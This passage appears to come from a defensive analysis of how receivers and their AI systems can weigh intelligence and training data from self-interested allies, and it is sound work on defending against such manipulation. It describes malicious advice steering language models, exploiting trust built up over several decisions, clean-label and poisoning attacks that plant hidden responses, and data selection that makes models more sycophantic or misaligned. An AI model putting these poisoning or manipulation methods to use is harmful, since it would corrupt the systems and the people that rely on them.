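The experiments support reading each report separately before combining them. The reading model should see one report, without the others or the partner's name, and should answer specific questions about what the informant saw, on what date, and which details conflict with each other. Software can then check many of the flaws the model names, for example by recalculating a confidence interval or catching a wrong weekday like the one in the Niger papers. Asking "Is anything wrong with this report?" isn't useful, because the answer was yes for every valid claim in Pradhan and Goley's test. Pradhan and Goley showed that models can find flaws when they read a report on its own, but didn't test whether passing those findings to a second step improves the final estimate.

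Robinson and colleagues did test a version of this in their own tasks. They made three separate requests to the same model. One extracted the action that the adviser wanted. Another rated that action without seeing the adviser's words, and a third chose an action with no advice at all. A formula then combined the results. Trust in the adviser, *t*, starts at 0.5, and each rating *v* updates it:

*L* = (1 + *v*) / 2

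*P* = *L* × *t* / (*L* × *t* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *t*))

new *t* = *t* + 0.5 × |*v*| × (*P* − *t*)

When the adviser and the model disagree, the software follows the adviser only if *t* is higher than the model's usual success rate without help.

This formula raised performance under malicious advice by 36.4 points, compared with 18.1 for a prompt warning that the advice might be manipulative. On the code task, the formula raised it by 22.5 points and the warning by only 0.8. When the advice was helpful, the formula lowered performance by 17.2 points and the warning by 15.6. Models with the formula solved about 67% of tasks with a malicious adviser and 74% with a helpful one, compared with 71% on their own, so in effect they mostly ignored the advice.

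This is because the formula lets a first piece of advice override a model that succeeds alone 70% of the time only if the advice is rated above 0.89, and helpful advice averaged 0.54. Trust builds up over several decisions, so a partner could exploit a good record here too. After five pieces of advice rated 0.54, trust reaches 0.79, and one harmful piece rated −0.47 lowers it only to 0.74, so the software would follow the harmful advice.

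The value of such a safeguard depends on how often the adviser misleads. It gains 36.4 points when the advice is malicious and loses 17.2 when it is helpful, so it breaks even when about 32% of the advice is malicious (17.2 / (17.2 + 36.4)). Most allies mislead far less often than that on most subjects. The threshold is lower if acting on a false report does much more harm than missing a true one, as with a strike on the wrong building.

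In the warehouse case, the model should only extract the claim that the building holds missile parts. Software then applies the discount from the interest map, so the model never chooses how much weight the claim gets. Nobody has tested this arrangement on intelligence reports. In the harness, Robinson's models could also check the advice against the websites or code available to them, whereas the receiver may have only the partner's word.

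Putting the rule in the prompt is a weaker alternative. Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen models a structured record of the evidence, then added a principle for weighing it. The principle raised the two larger models' response to source records by a further 39 and 47 points, but the smallest model showed no comparable response.

### Leaving caveats alone

A model that writes the final summary can still make a careful estimate seem more certain than it is by leaving out a word like "possibly". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research in which models favoured decisive language over hedging, and a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model given two conflicting documents picks one and presents its answer as fact without telling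 the reader about the conflict.

*Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for medical summaries, offers a way to measure what summaries lose. It counts how many of the source's claims appear in the summary, then how many of those keep the same degree of certainty. If "A dock worker said the crates held missile parts" became "The crates held missile parts", the claim would be counted as included but not as keeping its degree of certainty. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) adds questions for checking any summary, such as whether it omits words like "may" or presents one source's claim as a consensus.

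If the intake record stores each caveat as a separate item, software can print the caveats word for word beside the claim and list any report that disagrees, so the model doesn't have to write caveats. The model writes the surrounding text but can't edit these items. This design follows from how the failures occur, but there seems to be no published trial of it with intelligence reports.

### Testing with planted reports

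An operator can test how a particular model treats reports from interested partners by giving it made-up reports whose correct treatment is known. The operator should run these tests on a copy of the system so that no made-up target ends up on a real target list.

Stating every probability in the prompt, as Shao and colleagues do, lets the operator calculate the right answer. In the warehouse example, the prompt would state the 10% starting estimate and the partner's error rates, and the partner would report that the parts are there. If the partner has no stake, the model should answer about 47%. If the partner wants a strike and so has a 30% chance of saying yes regardless, the answer should fall to about 21%. If the partner wants the building spared and says yes anyway, the answer should stay at 47%. A model that lowers its answer whenever a prompt mentions interests will get the last case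 wrong.

The test should then present the same reports in forms that are harder to judge: with the source's interest described in a separate document, inside a ten-page file, and with technical detail that adds no evidence. Half of the planted claims should be true, so that a model can't pass by rejecting everything.

The operator should also repeat the name-swap test suggested for grading software, and run a similar test that changes the report's language. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested two sources that were each right 80% of the time. One model in effect treated a source described as white as 78% reliable and one described as Black as 69% reliable. The gap arose because the model declined to assess the Black source's information 46% of the time, against 9% for the white source, not because it trusted the Black source less when it used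 the report. A test that looked only at answered cases would have missed this, so the operator needs to count refusals too. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that a model can be more likely to repeat a false report in some languages than in others. It tested models with minimal reasoning, and stronger settings may reduce the effect, but a partner that normally reports in two languages could discover by accident which one makes the system more likely to accept its reports.

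## Training models on data that partners supply

A partner can influence a system before it sends any report, by supplying the model's training examples. The clearest current case is Ukraine's Avengers Labs, a platform for training military AI. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine) describes 5 million battlefield frames, labelled for tanks, artillery, infantry and drones, mostly from the army's DELTA combat system. In August 2026 Ukraine agreed to make Britain the first foreign partner with access (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). In *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026), a defence source says that Britain may use the data for "decision support and target identification functions".

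Nothing public suggests that Ukraine has slanted the images it supplies. But they come from one war and one army's cameras, and a model trained on them will reflect Ukraine's own view of which objects matter.

A false report about the warehouse distorts one estimate, and the receiver can withdraw it, but skewed training data affect every later image the model labels, including images from the receiver's own drones. Suppose a partner reports hostile trucks at the warehouse, and the receiver's drone, using a model trained on that partner's images, also labels the trucks hostile. The intake record would trace the drone's label to the receiver's camera, so the software would count two origins. To catch this, the record has to name both the sensor and the partners whose data trained the model.

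### Accurate images, chosen by the partner

Suppose the partner's rival drives green pickups, and the receiver is training a model to recognise hostile vehicles. The receiver has 100 images of green pickups, 10 of them taken during attacks. The partner adds 300 images of the rival's pickups, all taken during real attacks and correctly labelled hostile.

| Images of green pickups | Hostile | Not hostile | Share hostile |
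|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's own | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Partner's | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| Combined | 310 | 90 | 78% |

A model that judges only by vehicle type will now give any green pickup a 78% chance of being hostile. The odds have risen 31-fold, which has the same effect as attaching a report with a likelihood ratio of 31 to every green pickup the system sees. If the system flags anything above 50%, just over 80 such images would have been enough to get green pickups flagged.

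Checking each image and label would find no error. The partner may not even intend the bias, since its soldiers film the rival when it attacks, and nobody films civilians driving pickups to market.

Correcting for the overall number of hostile images doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the receiver also has 900 images of other vehicles, 90 of them hostile. The partner's images quadruple the odds that an image in the whole collection is labeled "hostile", so the receiver divides all the model's odds by four. The model's estimated chance of being hostile is still 46% for green pickups, and it falls from 10% to under 3% for other vehicles. The receiver has to make a separate correction for each type of vehicle, which requires knowing how often each type is really hostile.

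A real model can also use other details in the images. If every attack image shows a mounted gun, the model may learn to rely on the gun and treat unarmed pickups correctly. The receiver can find out whether it has only by testing it on unarmed green pickups.

Theory suggests that selecting which examples a model trains on can strongly affect its behaviour. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021) cites a result about an attacker who can replace some training examples with other correctly labelled ones. Replacing a number close to the square root of the total, or very roughly 1,000 in a million, can make an error on one chosen case almost certain. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) shows a similar effect in language models. The researchers selected 25,000 pairs of answers from 740,000 existing pairs, and training on the selected pairs made models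 more sycophantic, or more misaligned, than training on a random subset did.

### Training together without sharing images

Allies that won't hand over their images can use federated learning, in which each partner trains a shared model on its own computers.

1. A central server sends the current model to every partner.
2. Each partner trains it on its own data and returns only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.
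3. The server averages the changes, often giving more weight to partners with more data, and applies the result to the model.

This protects the partners' secrets, but it also prevents the receiver from counting the green pickups. The receiver sees only long lists of numbers, and one extreme list can shift the average by any amount.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two alternatives to averaging the changes that partners propose to a model's parameters. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If five partners propose changes to one parameter and the trimmed mean drops one value at each end, it averages the middle three.

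| Proposed changes | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest: 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| One cheats: 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Three cheat together: 0.10, 0.12, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Both replacements work well when only one contributor cheats. When three of the five cheat together, both do worse than the ordinary average, because they rely on most contributors being honest. Allies that share a rival can easily form a dishonest majority.

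Even an honest majority can't remove a cheat's influence entirely. Yin and colleagues showed that, for a standard class of problems, no method can reduce the error below roughly:

*α*/√*n* + 1/√(*nm*)

Here *m* is the number of partners, *n* is the number of examples each one holds, and *α* is the share of partners that cheat. With 10,000 examples each and a fifth of the partners cheating, the first term is 0.002 however many partners join. The second falls from about 0.003 with ten partners to 0.001 with a hundred. (The formula leaves out constant factors.)

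### Honest partners who look like cheats

Yin and colleagues assume that all honest contributors draw their data from the same source, but allies draw theirs from different ones. A partner that films in snow will send different updates from partners that film in desert, and a rule that treats outliers as suspect will discount its updates. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that some rules may even mistake an attack placed in the middle of the honest updates for the consensus. According to *ProDiGy* (2025), the more the partners' data differ, the harder it is to tell a dishonest partner from an honest one.

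Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested such rules on medical data from groups of four to six hospitals, which is closer to the size of an alliance than the 20 to 100 simulated participants in most studies. When the median was used to combine updates, a Swiss hospital with only 30 patients in the heart disease data had about half the influence of an equal share. The largest centre in the skin cancer data, with 9,930 images, also had about half an equal share. Each had the most unusual updates in its group.

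Some defences also need more participants than a small group has. Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least five participants to withstand one cheat, and a stricter rule called Bulyan needs seven. With four participants and two cheats, none of the robust rules Malkani examined is valid.

Weighting partners by the size of their data creates another weakness. The largest skin cancer centre held 53.4% of the images, so the weighted median always equalled that centre's update, even when every centre was honest. When that centre attacked, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of random guessing. A country that supplies most of an alliance's images would have the same power. Malkani advises filtering the updates without weights and applying any weights afterwards.

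The median can also do more harm than the plain average. In the heart disease data, one simulated attacker kept its changes within the normal spread of the honest ones. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points of accuracy under the median and almost nothing under the average.

Centred clipping, which limits how far any one update can shift the result, worked best overall in Malkani's tests. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that clipping can fail when partners' data differ greatly and many of them cheat. Malkani's results are the better guide when only one partner is suspect, but they are less reassuring if several allies share an interest in misleading the system.

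### Making honesty pay

These rules limit the damage from cheating without removing the reason to cheat. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, studied participants who train together but compete afterwards, such as firms that each want the best model. Each participant's reward is:

average error of the others − *λ* × its own error

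A large *λ* means that the participant cares mostly about its own accuracy. In the simplest version, everyone sends the server an estimate of the same quantity and gets back the average. A participant can distort the estimate it sends, then privately correct the average for its own distortion. As long as anyone uses the average, the others gain by distorting more, so the game has no stable outcome with limited distortion.

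Dorner and colleagues propose charging each participant *C* times the squared distance between its message and the average, and sharing the money among the others. With five participants, honesty becomes a stable outcome once *C* exceeds 1/15. In the earlier example, the partner that sent 2.00 would pay about 2.1*C*, and the other four would each receive about half of *C*. If everyone is honest, the expected payments cancel out.

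The researchers tested this on handwriting from 3,597 people and on a collection of tweets. With a large enough penalty, participants did best by adding almost no noise. Using the median instead of the average, without a penalty, didn't remove the incentive to add noise, because participants could do as much damage as before by adding more.

Allies may not want to fine each other. As an alternative, Dorner and colleagues proposed sending a less accurate result to any participant whose message looks suspicious, but they later found a gap in their proof. A participant that ignores the server's result loses nothing when the result gets worse, so the threat wouldn't deter an ally that already has a good model and joins only to influence the receiver's.

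Dorner's theory also assumes that competitors want everyone else's model to be bad, whereas the warehouse partner wants the receiver to have a good model that is wrong about green pickups. The theory's result for a single estimate covers participants who deliberately push the estimate in one direction, but its result for training over many rounds covers only random noise. The researchers acknowledge that honest participants with unusual data may pay large penalties, and that a big enough group of colluders can move the average towards itself.

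Later work looks at paying for the data themselves. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that if the expected payment doesn't depend on the data's content, a contributor does better to invent data and avoid the cost of collecting them. Rewarding an ally for the number of images it sends would create this incentive. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) instead bases rewards on a statistical comparison of each contributor's data with the others'. Truthful sharing is then a stable outcome if everyone's data come from the same distribution, but allies are again unlikely to meet this condition.

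### Checks the receiver can run

A partner that supplies only a tiny share of the data still needs checking. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a few hundred altered documents were enough to plant a hidden response in language models of several sizes. The number of documents needed barely changed with model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The models otherwise behaved normally, so a general quality test could miss the change.

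The most useful check is to test the model on images that the receiver collected itself and that no partner has seen. These should include ordinary green pickups, which the partner left out of its data, and the receiver should score each vehicle type separately because overall accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose green pickups make up 5% of the test images and the skewed model flags them all. Its accuracy on green pickups falls from 90% to 10%, but its overall accuracy falls by only 4 points, and the partner's other images may have raised overall accuracy by more than that.

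The tests should also measure false alarms. Ukraine's defence ministry says that a system trained on the Avengers data detects 70% of enemy targets in real time, but its announcement does not include how often the system marks other things as targets. Without that rate, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of a detection.

Trusted test data can also remove the need to assume that most partners are honest. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only one honest partner besides the server, provided the server has its own reliable data. On standard image tests, the method did better than the median and the trimmed mean.

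The receiver can also train the model with and without each partner's data and compare the results by subject. In the pickup example, leaving out the partner's data lowers the estimate for green pickups from 78% to 10%. Since the partner gains from that difference, the receiver should examine those images first and ask for a random sample of everything the partner filmed. The difference alone doesn't prove that the partner slanted its data, because the partner may be the only one that has seen the rival attack.

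A fall in overall accuracy when a partner leaves is weak evidence about its honesty, because its good data go too. Malkani measured this effect by training matched models that differed only in whether a hospital attacked or was absent. When the largest skin cancer centre attacked, the unweighted median lost 11.3 points, 7.5 of which it would also have lost if the centre had been absent. Malkani could run training 54,214 times because the models were simple. A receiver with a large model may be limited to repeating the final stage of training or using a smaller model in its place.

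A newer method, SALVE, searches the data directly for hidden effects. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, it recovered written prompts that reflected the trait the researchers had selected for. A receiver could run it on each partner's data, although nobody seems to have tried it on military images.

All these checks are easier with a copy of the data, but Ukraine doesn't let British companies download the Avengers dataset, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. Ukraine also removes identifying details and delays release to protect soldiers still fighting. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder for a company to have someone else check the labels, or to retrain without some of the images after a dispute. Published rules would help, but Kot, Nebe and Taddeo (2025), in *Ethical,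 legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, found that, across NATO and the Five Eyes, only Germany, Britain and the United States had published any for controlling battlefield data. The receiver therefore has to negotiate its rights to test and retrain before training starts.

If a partner's data turn out to be skewed, the receiver needs a way to remove their effect on the model. Adding good data is a poor substitute, since Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakened a planted response only slowly. The receiver should tag every example with its supplier, log which model versions used it, and save a copy of the model before adding each partner's data. It can then retrain from that copy without that partner's data.

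Removing a dishonest partner's influence is harder in federated learning. Honest partners compute their updates from the shared model, so once it includes the dishonest partner's changes, subtracting those changes isn't enough. The server has to return to a copy saved before the changes and repeat the later rounds with the other partners' help. Alternatively, the receiver can train a separate model on each partner's data and combine the models' answers, which lets it drop one partner's model immediately. Each model then learns from fewer examples and will probably be less accurate.

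## Verifying a partner's claim

Capping a partner's influence limits the harm a false claim can do, but finding out whether the claim is true requires evidence the partner doesn't control. After the discount for the partner's interest, the probability that the warehouse holds missile parts is 21%. The receiver can test the claim in six ways, listed here roughly from least to most expensive.

| Check | Main cost | What it can often settle | What it seldom settles |
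|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the partner for its raw data | Some irritation | Whether the partner's summary matches its evidence | Whether the evidence is genuine or complete |
| Buy commercial imagery | Money, and a wait for clear skies | Locations, vehicles, large movements | Contents of buildings; intentions |
| Task the receiver's own sensors | Time away from other targets | The same in finer detail, plus radio traffic | Intentions, unless it intercepts the right conversation |
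| Ask a partner with a different interest | A favour, and some risk of exposing the first partner's report | Who people are and which side they are on | Matters that only the first partner can see |
| Question the source directly | The first partner's goodwill | How the source knows, and whether the story holds together | Things the source wrongly believes |
| Wait for the outcome | Possibly the chance to act | Predictions with a date | Secrets that never come out |

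The receiver has asked for all of A-17's photographs and got only four, but it can still ask for the original-language notes of his interview with the dock worker. These could show exactly what the dock worker told him, but a partner that invented an informant can invent his notes too. A refusal is weak evidence of a lie if the partner refuses everyone. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Washington warned its European allies of the invasion but withheld raw intercepts and reports from many of them. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, argues that this added to their doubts, but the warnings were true.

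Outsiders could check part of those warnings using commercial images, Telegram posts and, reportedly, soldiers' use of dating apps. Huminski notes that such methods can show where forces are and where they are moving, but not what leaders intend. Intercepts sometimes can, as when the United States picked up Russian officials worrying that an invasion would cost more than Putin realised. Most receivers lack such access, which is often why they rely on a partner.

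The receiver should buy an image from the company that operates the satellite rather than accept a copy from the partner. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, warns that AI can now produce satellite pictures of deployments that never happened, and concludes that only human observers on the ground can reliably tell real deployments from forged ones. That conclusion is too strong for a single image with a known supplier and a valid signature, although someone on the ground would still have to open one of the crates to check what is inside.

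Originator control stops the receiver from showing partner A's report to partner B. The receiver can still ask B about five buildings in the district, so that the question doesn't reveal which one matters. If A won't let anyone meet its informant, as Germany refused with Curveball, the receiver can send questions through A and include one whose answer it already knows. For example, if its own images show that the crates went in by the north door, it can ask which door was used. If the informant says "north", he was probably there, although he may still be wrong about what the crates held.

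Waiting works best if the partner first commits to a prediction. If the partner claims that a building is a missile store, the receiver can ask what should happen there in the next two weeks if the claim is true, and record the answer before looking. A partner with good access can often name something specific, such as the arrival of a transporter.

Claims about locations and movements can usually be checked, often in more than one way. Claims about intentions and claims that rest on one protected informant seldom can be. A claim that a warehouse holds missile parts falls in between, because nobody can see through the roof but the parts may leave signs outside.

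### A satellite over the warehouse

Suppose buildings with missile parts tend to have special transporters or extra guards outside. An analyst with a good image finds such signs at 70% of the buildings that hold parts and wrongly reports them at 5% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore 14, compared with 3 for the ordinary military trucks in the earlier example.

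Of 1,000 similar warehouses, the partner says that 419 hold parts, and 86 of those do. The satellite check will be positive for about 60 of the 86 and about 17 of the other 333.

- If the check is positive, the probability is 60 / 77, or about 78%.
- If it is negative, 26 of the remaining 342 buildings still hold parts, which is about 8%.

The check is worth its cost only if the receiver would act differently at 78% than at 8%.

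The calculation assumes that the satellite's mistakes are unrelated to the partner's. Of the partner's 333 false yeses, 270 come from its interest in saying yes and 63 are honest errors. Suppose that misleading trucks caused the honest errors and that the same trucks fool the satellite analyst half the time. The analyst then wrongly confirms about 45 buildings instead of 17, and the partner's claim is only 57% likely to be true after a positive result. A second image of the same parked trucks would add almost no information.

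A partner that learns what the analysts look for can also exploit the check by reporting empty buildings that happen to have guards and transporters outside. The receiver should keep its criteria secret from the partner and make sure that the image tests the part of the claim the partner might have invented. In Curveball's case, satellite photographs confirmed that the buildings existed, which nobody had reason to doubt.

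### Israel's claims about UNRWA staff

In January 2024 Israel alleged that 12 employees of UNRWA, the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees, had taken part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. UNRWA fired the accused staff, and the United States and other donors paused their funding, according to Responsible Statecraft. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken called the evidence "highly, highly credible".

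In February, after these decisions, the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior American analysts, assessed with "low confidence" that a handful of UNRWA staff had taken part. Asharq Al-Awsat explains that this rating means the claim is plausible but the agencies can't say anything stronger. American officials said that Israel had not shared the raw intelligence behind its claims. According to The New Arab, a person familiar with the council's report said it noted that Israeli bias against UNRWA had affected Israel's assessments.

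Some of Israel's allegations were easier to check than others. *US Intel Has 'Low Confidence' in Israeli Claim* reports that The Washington Post obtained a video of an UNRWA social worker loading an Israeli's body into a vehicle, and that social media photographs matched the man and the vehicle. According to Fox News, Israel also said that 10% of UNRWA's roughly 12,000 employees in Gaza, or about 1,200 people, had some affiliation with Hamas, usually political. Photographs can't establish an affiliation, and because Hamas governed Gaza, an outsider might also disagree with Israel about what counts as one. The UN's internal investigators examined 19 employees and concluded in August 2024 that nine may have taken part in the attack.

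Fox News and an anti-war site ran conflicting headlines about the same American assessment. Fox wrote that American intelligence had confirmed some of the claims, while the site wrote that American intelligence had low confidence in them. A confidence level describes how good the evidence is, not how probable the claim is. An analyst can think a claim is 70% likely and have low confidence in that figure because all the evidence comes from one interested partner. Software that converts "low confidence" into a low probability will underestimate how likely such claims are, so it needs separate fields for confidence and probability.

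### Random audits

A receiver can't check every report, but the partner doesn't know in advance which ones it will check. Let *G* be what the partner gains from a successful lie, *L* the penalty if the receiver catches it, and *p* the chance of being caught. If a caught lie brings no gain, lying is worth on average:

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

A partner's expected payoff from a false claim falls below zero when *p*, the chance of detection, is greater than *G* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from the deception and *L* is the penalty if caught. If the penalty is four times the gain, the chance of detection must be more than 20%. If the audit comes only after a strike, the partner keeps the gain even when caught, so the chance of detection must be greater than *G* / *L*.

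| Penalty compared with the gain | Detection needed if a caught lie gains nothing | Detection needed if the partner keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 67% | No audit rate is enough |
| Equal | 50% | 100% |
| Four times | 20% | 25% |
| Nine times | 10% | 11% |

An audit can miss a lie, so the share of claims audited has to be higher than the desired chance of detection. If an audit of a false claim exposes the lie half the time, a 20% chance of detection requires auditing 40% of the partner's claims.

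The receiver also has to distinguish lies from mistakes. The honest partner in the warehouse example says yes to 170 buildings in 1,000, and 90 of those are empty. The satellite check would contradict about 64% of its yeses, because missile parts are rare and the check sometimes misses them. A partner that says yes to every building would fail the check about 89% of the time. A receiver that punished every failed check would often punish honest partners. In 20 audits, it should expect about 13 failures from the honest partner and 18 from the other, so only the failure rate over many audits is good grounds for a penalty.

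Alliances usually keep penalties small for this reason, and because cutting off or accusing a partner also hurts the receiver. Interpol, through which the police of 196 countries exchange requests, can restrict members that misuse its system but doesn't publish their names. In *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (Tatlow, 2026), a spokesperson says that confidentiality "encourages constructive engagement with the country concerned" and protects cooperation against other crimes. Confidentiality also prevents other members from learning from the penalty.

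If the penalty is only half the gain from lying, auditing one report in ten will deter nobody. The gain varies much more than the penalty, so the audit rate should rise with the gain. The partner in the earlier calculation has ten future exchanges to lose, each worth 1 unit. Deterring a lie worth 2 units requires a 17% chance of detection, and deterring one worth 50 units requires 83%. At the second rate, the receiver may as well check every such claim before acting on it.

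Software can also penalize a partner without a minister having to announce it. If the partner's failure rate on a subject is too high, the software raises *q*, the chance that the partner would say yes regardless. Raising *q* from 5% to 30% means the partner's next yes lifts the warehouse estimate to 21% instead of 38%. The worse the partner's record, the more influence it loses. The penalty can deter the partner only if the partner knows about the rule beforehand.

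The draw that selects reports for audit should happen after the reports arrive, by a method that nobody on either side can predict. If an officer cancels an audit, the system should record who did it and why, since staff will be tempted to spare the partners they work with most closely.

### Paying partners for accuracy

The receiver could reward accuracy instead of punishing lies. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens, and a proper scoring rule is one under which an honest forecast brings the highest expected payment. A common example, with a maximum of 10 units, is:

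payment = 10 × (1 − (outcome − forecast)²)

The outcome is 1 if the warehouse holds missile parts and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the partner privately believes the probability is 20%. It can expect 8.4 units if it reports 20% and about 7.4 if it reports 51%, so it expects to lose about 1 unit by exaggerating. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the many proper scoring rules differ in how strongly they encourage an expert to gather costly information before forecasting.

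The rule fails if the partner cares what the receiver does with the forecast. Suppose the receiver will strike above 50%, and a strike is worth 5 units to the partner. By reporting 51%, the partner now loses 1 unit and gains 5. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to predict rain.

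Boutilier subtracts the partner's benefit from the decision from its payment. In the warehouse case, the receiver would pay the accuracy score and take back 5 units whenever it strikes. The partner then gains nothing extra from a strike, so honesty again earns it the most. Boutilier proved that when the receiver knows the partner's interests exactly, every payment rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus this benefit. The partner doesn't need to know the receiver's strike threshold in advance, only which decision the receiver took.

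In practice, a receiver can only estimate what a strike is worth to its partner. If it subtracts 4.5 units when the true value is 5, the partner still gains 0.5 from a strike. The partner will then exaggerate whenever it loses less than 0.5 by doing so, which here means whenever it believes the probability is above about 28%. Boutilier shows more generally that the incentive to misreport can't exceed twice the receiver's uncertainty about any one of the expert's benefits. The incentive is greatest close to the threshold, where a wrong decision also harms the receiver least.

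The partner also has to agree to take part. The accuracy score never exceeds 10 units, so a partner that valued a strike at 12 and expected the receiver to strike anyway would do better to offer no forecast and avoid the deduction. To guarantee participation, the receiver may have to pay as much as the partner's whole stake in the decision. Boutilier therefore recommends experts whose interests match the decision-maker's or are small by comparison, or who have no choice about answering. An ally might be a suitable source on shipping in a distant port, but not on its rival's warehouse. Hiding the threshold reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it.

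Accuracy scores also need an outcome, and often nobody learns what a building held. Peer prediction tries to avoid this problem by scoring each partner against another partner's answers. Rewarding agreement alone doesn't work, because two partners that always answered no would agree on every warehouse, while two honest partners with the usual error rates would agree on 81%. A better version subtracts the rate at which the partners' answers would match if each were describing a different warehouse. For two honest partners that rate is 72%, so they earn a bonus of 9 points. If one of them always says no, the bonus is zero.

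Collusion also defeats the better version. Suppose a rival of both partners owns half the warehouses, and both partners say yes to exactly those. Their answers agree 100% of the time when they are asked about the same warehouse and 50% of the time when they are asked about different ones, so they earn 50 points, more than five times the reward for honesty. They don't have to arrange this, since each only needs to know who owns the building. Peer prediction is therefore weakest among allies that share an enemy. The receiver can use it more safely with partners whose interests conflict, and can mix in questions it has already answered itself.

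### How Interpol checks its members

Police organisations have to check accusations from governments with political motives, and they publish more about how they do it than armies do. Interpol circulates Red Notices, which are requests from one member to the others to locate and arrest a person. Since 2016 the Notices and Diffusions Task Force, a team of lawyers, police officers and other specialists, has examined incoming requests. Interpol's *Compliance and review* sets out the steps.

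1. Software flags requests that may break the rules. Staff also look for warning signs, such as a recent change of government in the requesting country or evidence that another country has given the person refugee status.
2. If a doubt arises, the team asks the requesting country for more information, such as court documents. It may also ask another country why it refused to extradite the person.
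3. The team approves or refuses the request and explains any refusal to the requesting country.
4. If a country keeps sending requests that break the rules, Interpol can review all its requests more closely or suspend its right to send them.

Interpol adds Red Notices to its searchable database only after approval. But a country can send a wanted-person diffusion, a similar request that reaches other police forces by email before the review ends. The email includes a warning that nobody has approved the request yet, and each police force decides what to do in the meantime.

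Interpol's review team has 45 staff, according to Red Notice Monitor. Bromund reports in *Turkish Announcement on the Return of Internationally Wanted Suspects Raises Questions* that Interpol published 19,568 Red Notices in 2025, up from 15,548 in 2024. If the team hasn't grown, that is about 435 per staff member, not counting diffusions. In 2024 the team refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions, up from 1,598 the year before. The rise could mean more abuse or better detection.

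In 2021, Interpol refused or cancelled 483 of 23,716 wanted-person alerts (about 2%) on human rights or political grounds. It cited this figure in Euronews (2023) to defend its record. But according to Grossman Young & Hammond's *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL's CCF*, only 40% of the data examined in 2024 by the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files, a separate body that handles complaints, complied with the rules. Neither figure gives the true rate of abuse, because the first leaves out abusive alerts that Interpol missed and the second mostly covers people who had a reason to complain and often had a lawyer. A random audit of the 86,000 Red Notices in circulation would give a better estimate.

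Both bodies mainly test whether a request follows the rules. The commission's leaders told Interpol's assembly that the commission can't decide whether the facts that either side presents "are actually true" (INTERPOL, 2025). A government that invents a fraud charge and encloses a valid warrant may therefore pass. In an article on the website of a law firm that handles Interpol cases, Bromund writes that as Interpol became warier of Turkey's terrorism accusations, Turkey looked for other charges that would survive review. Any partner that can see why its claims fail could do the same.

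A government under scrutiny can also switch to a channel that is checked less closely. *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes*, Disclose's joint investigation with the BBC based on thousands of leaked documents, describes an example. Belarus, whose notices were under extra scrutiny, reported the car of an opposition figure, Veronika Tsepkalo, as stolen. Police stopped her at the border between Albania and Greece in August 2024 and seized the car. Nearly two months after the tactic came to light, Interpol removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from its database. A receiver that audits a partner's written reports but not its watchlists leaves a similar gap.

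Penalties appear to have been weak even when the evidence was strong. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Interpol's headquarters had to approve every notice from Moscow. In 2024 the commission reviewed 194 files linked to Russia and found that nearly half broke the rules. Disclose reports that Interpol has since eased the measures. Interpol told the BBC that some of the accusations were based on misunderstandings of its system or factual errors, according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026).

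Corrections often come too late. Moroccan police detained Idris Hasan, a Uyghur, at Casablanca airport in July 2021 because of a Red Notice that China had requested. Interpol cancelled the notice the next month, but he spent 43 months in jail. Interpol's commission has nine months to decide on a deletion request and often takes longer, according to *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026), a report by ECBA, an association of European defence lawyers. Applicants usually learn what the accusing country told the commission only when they read the decision, so they can't answer it in time.

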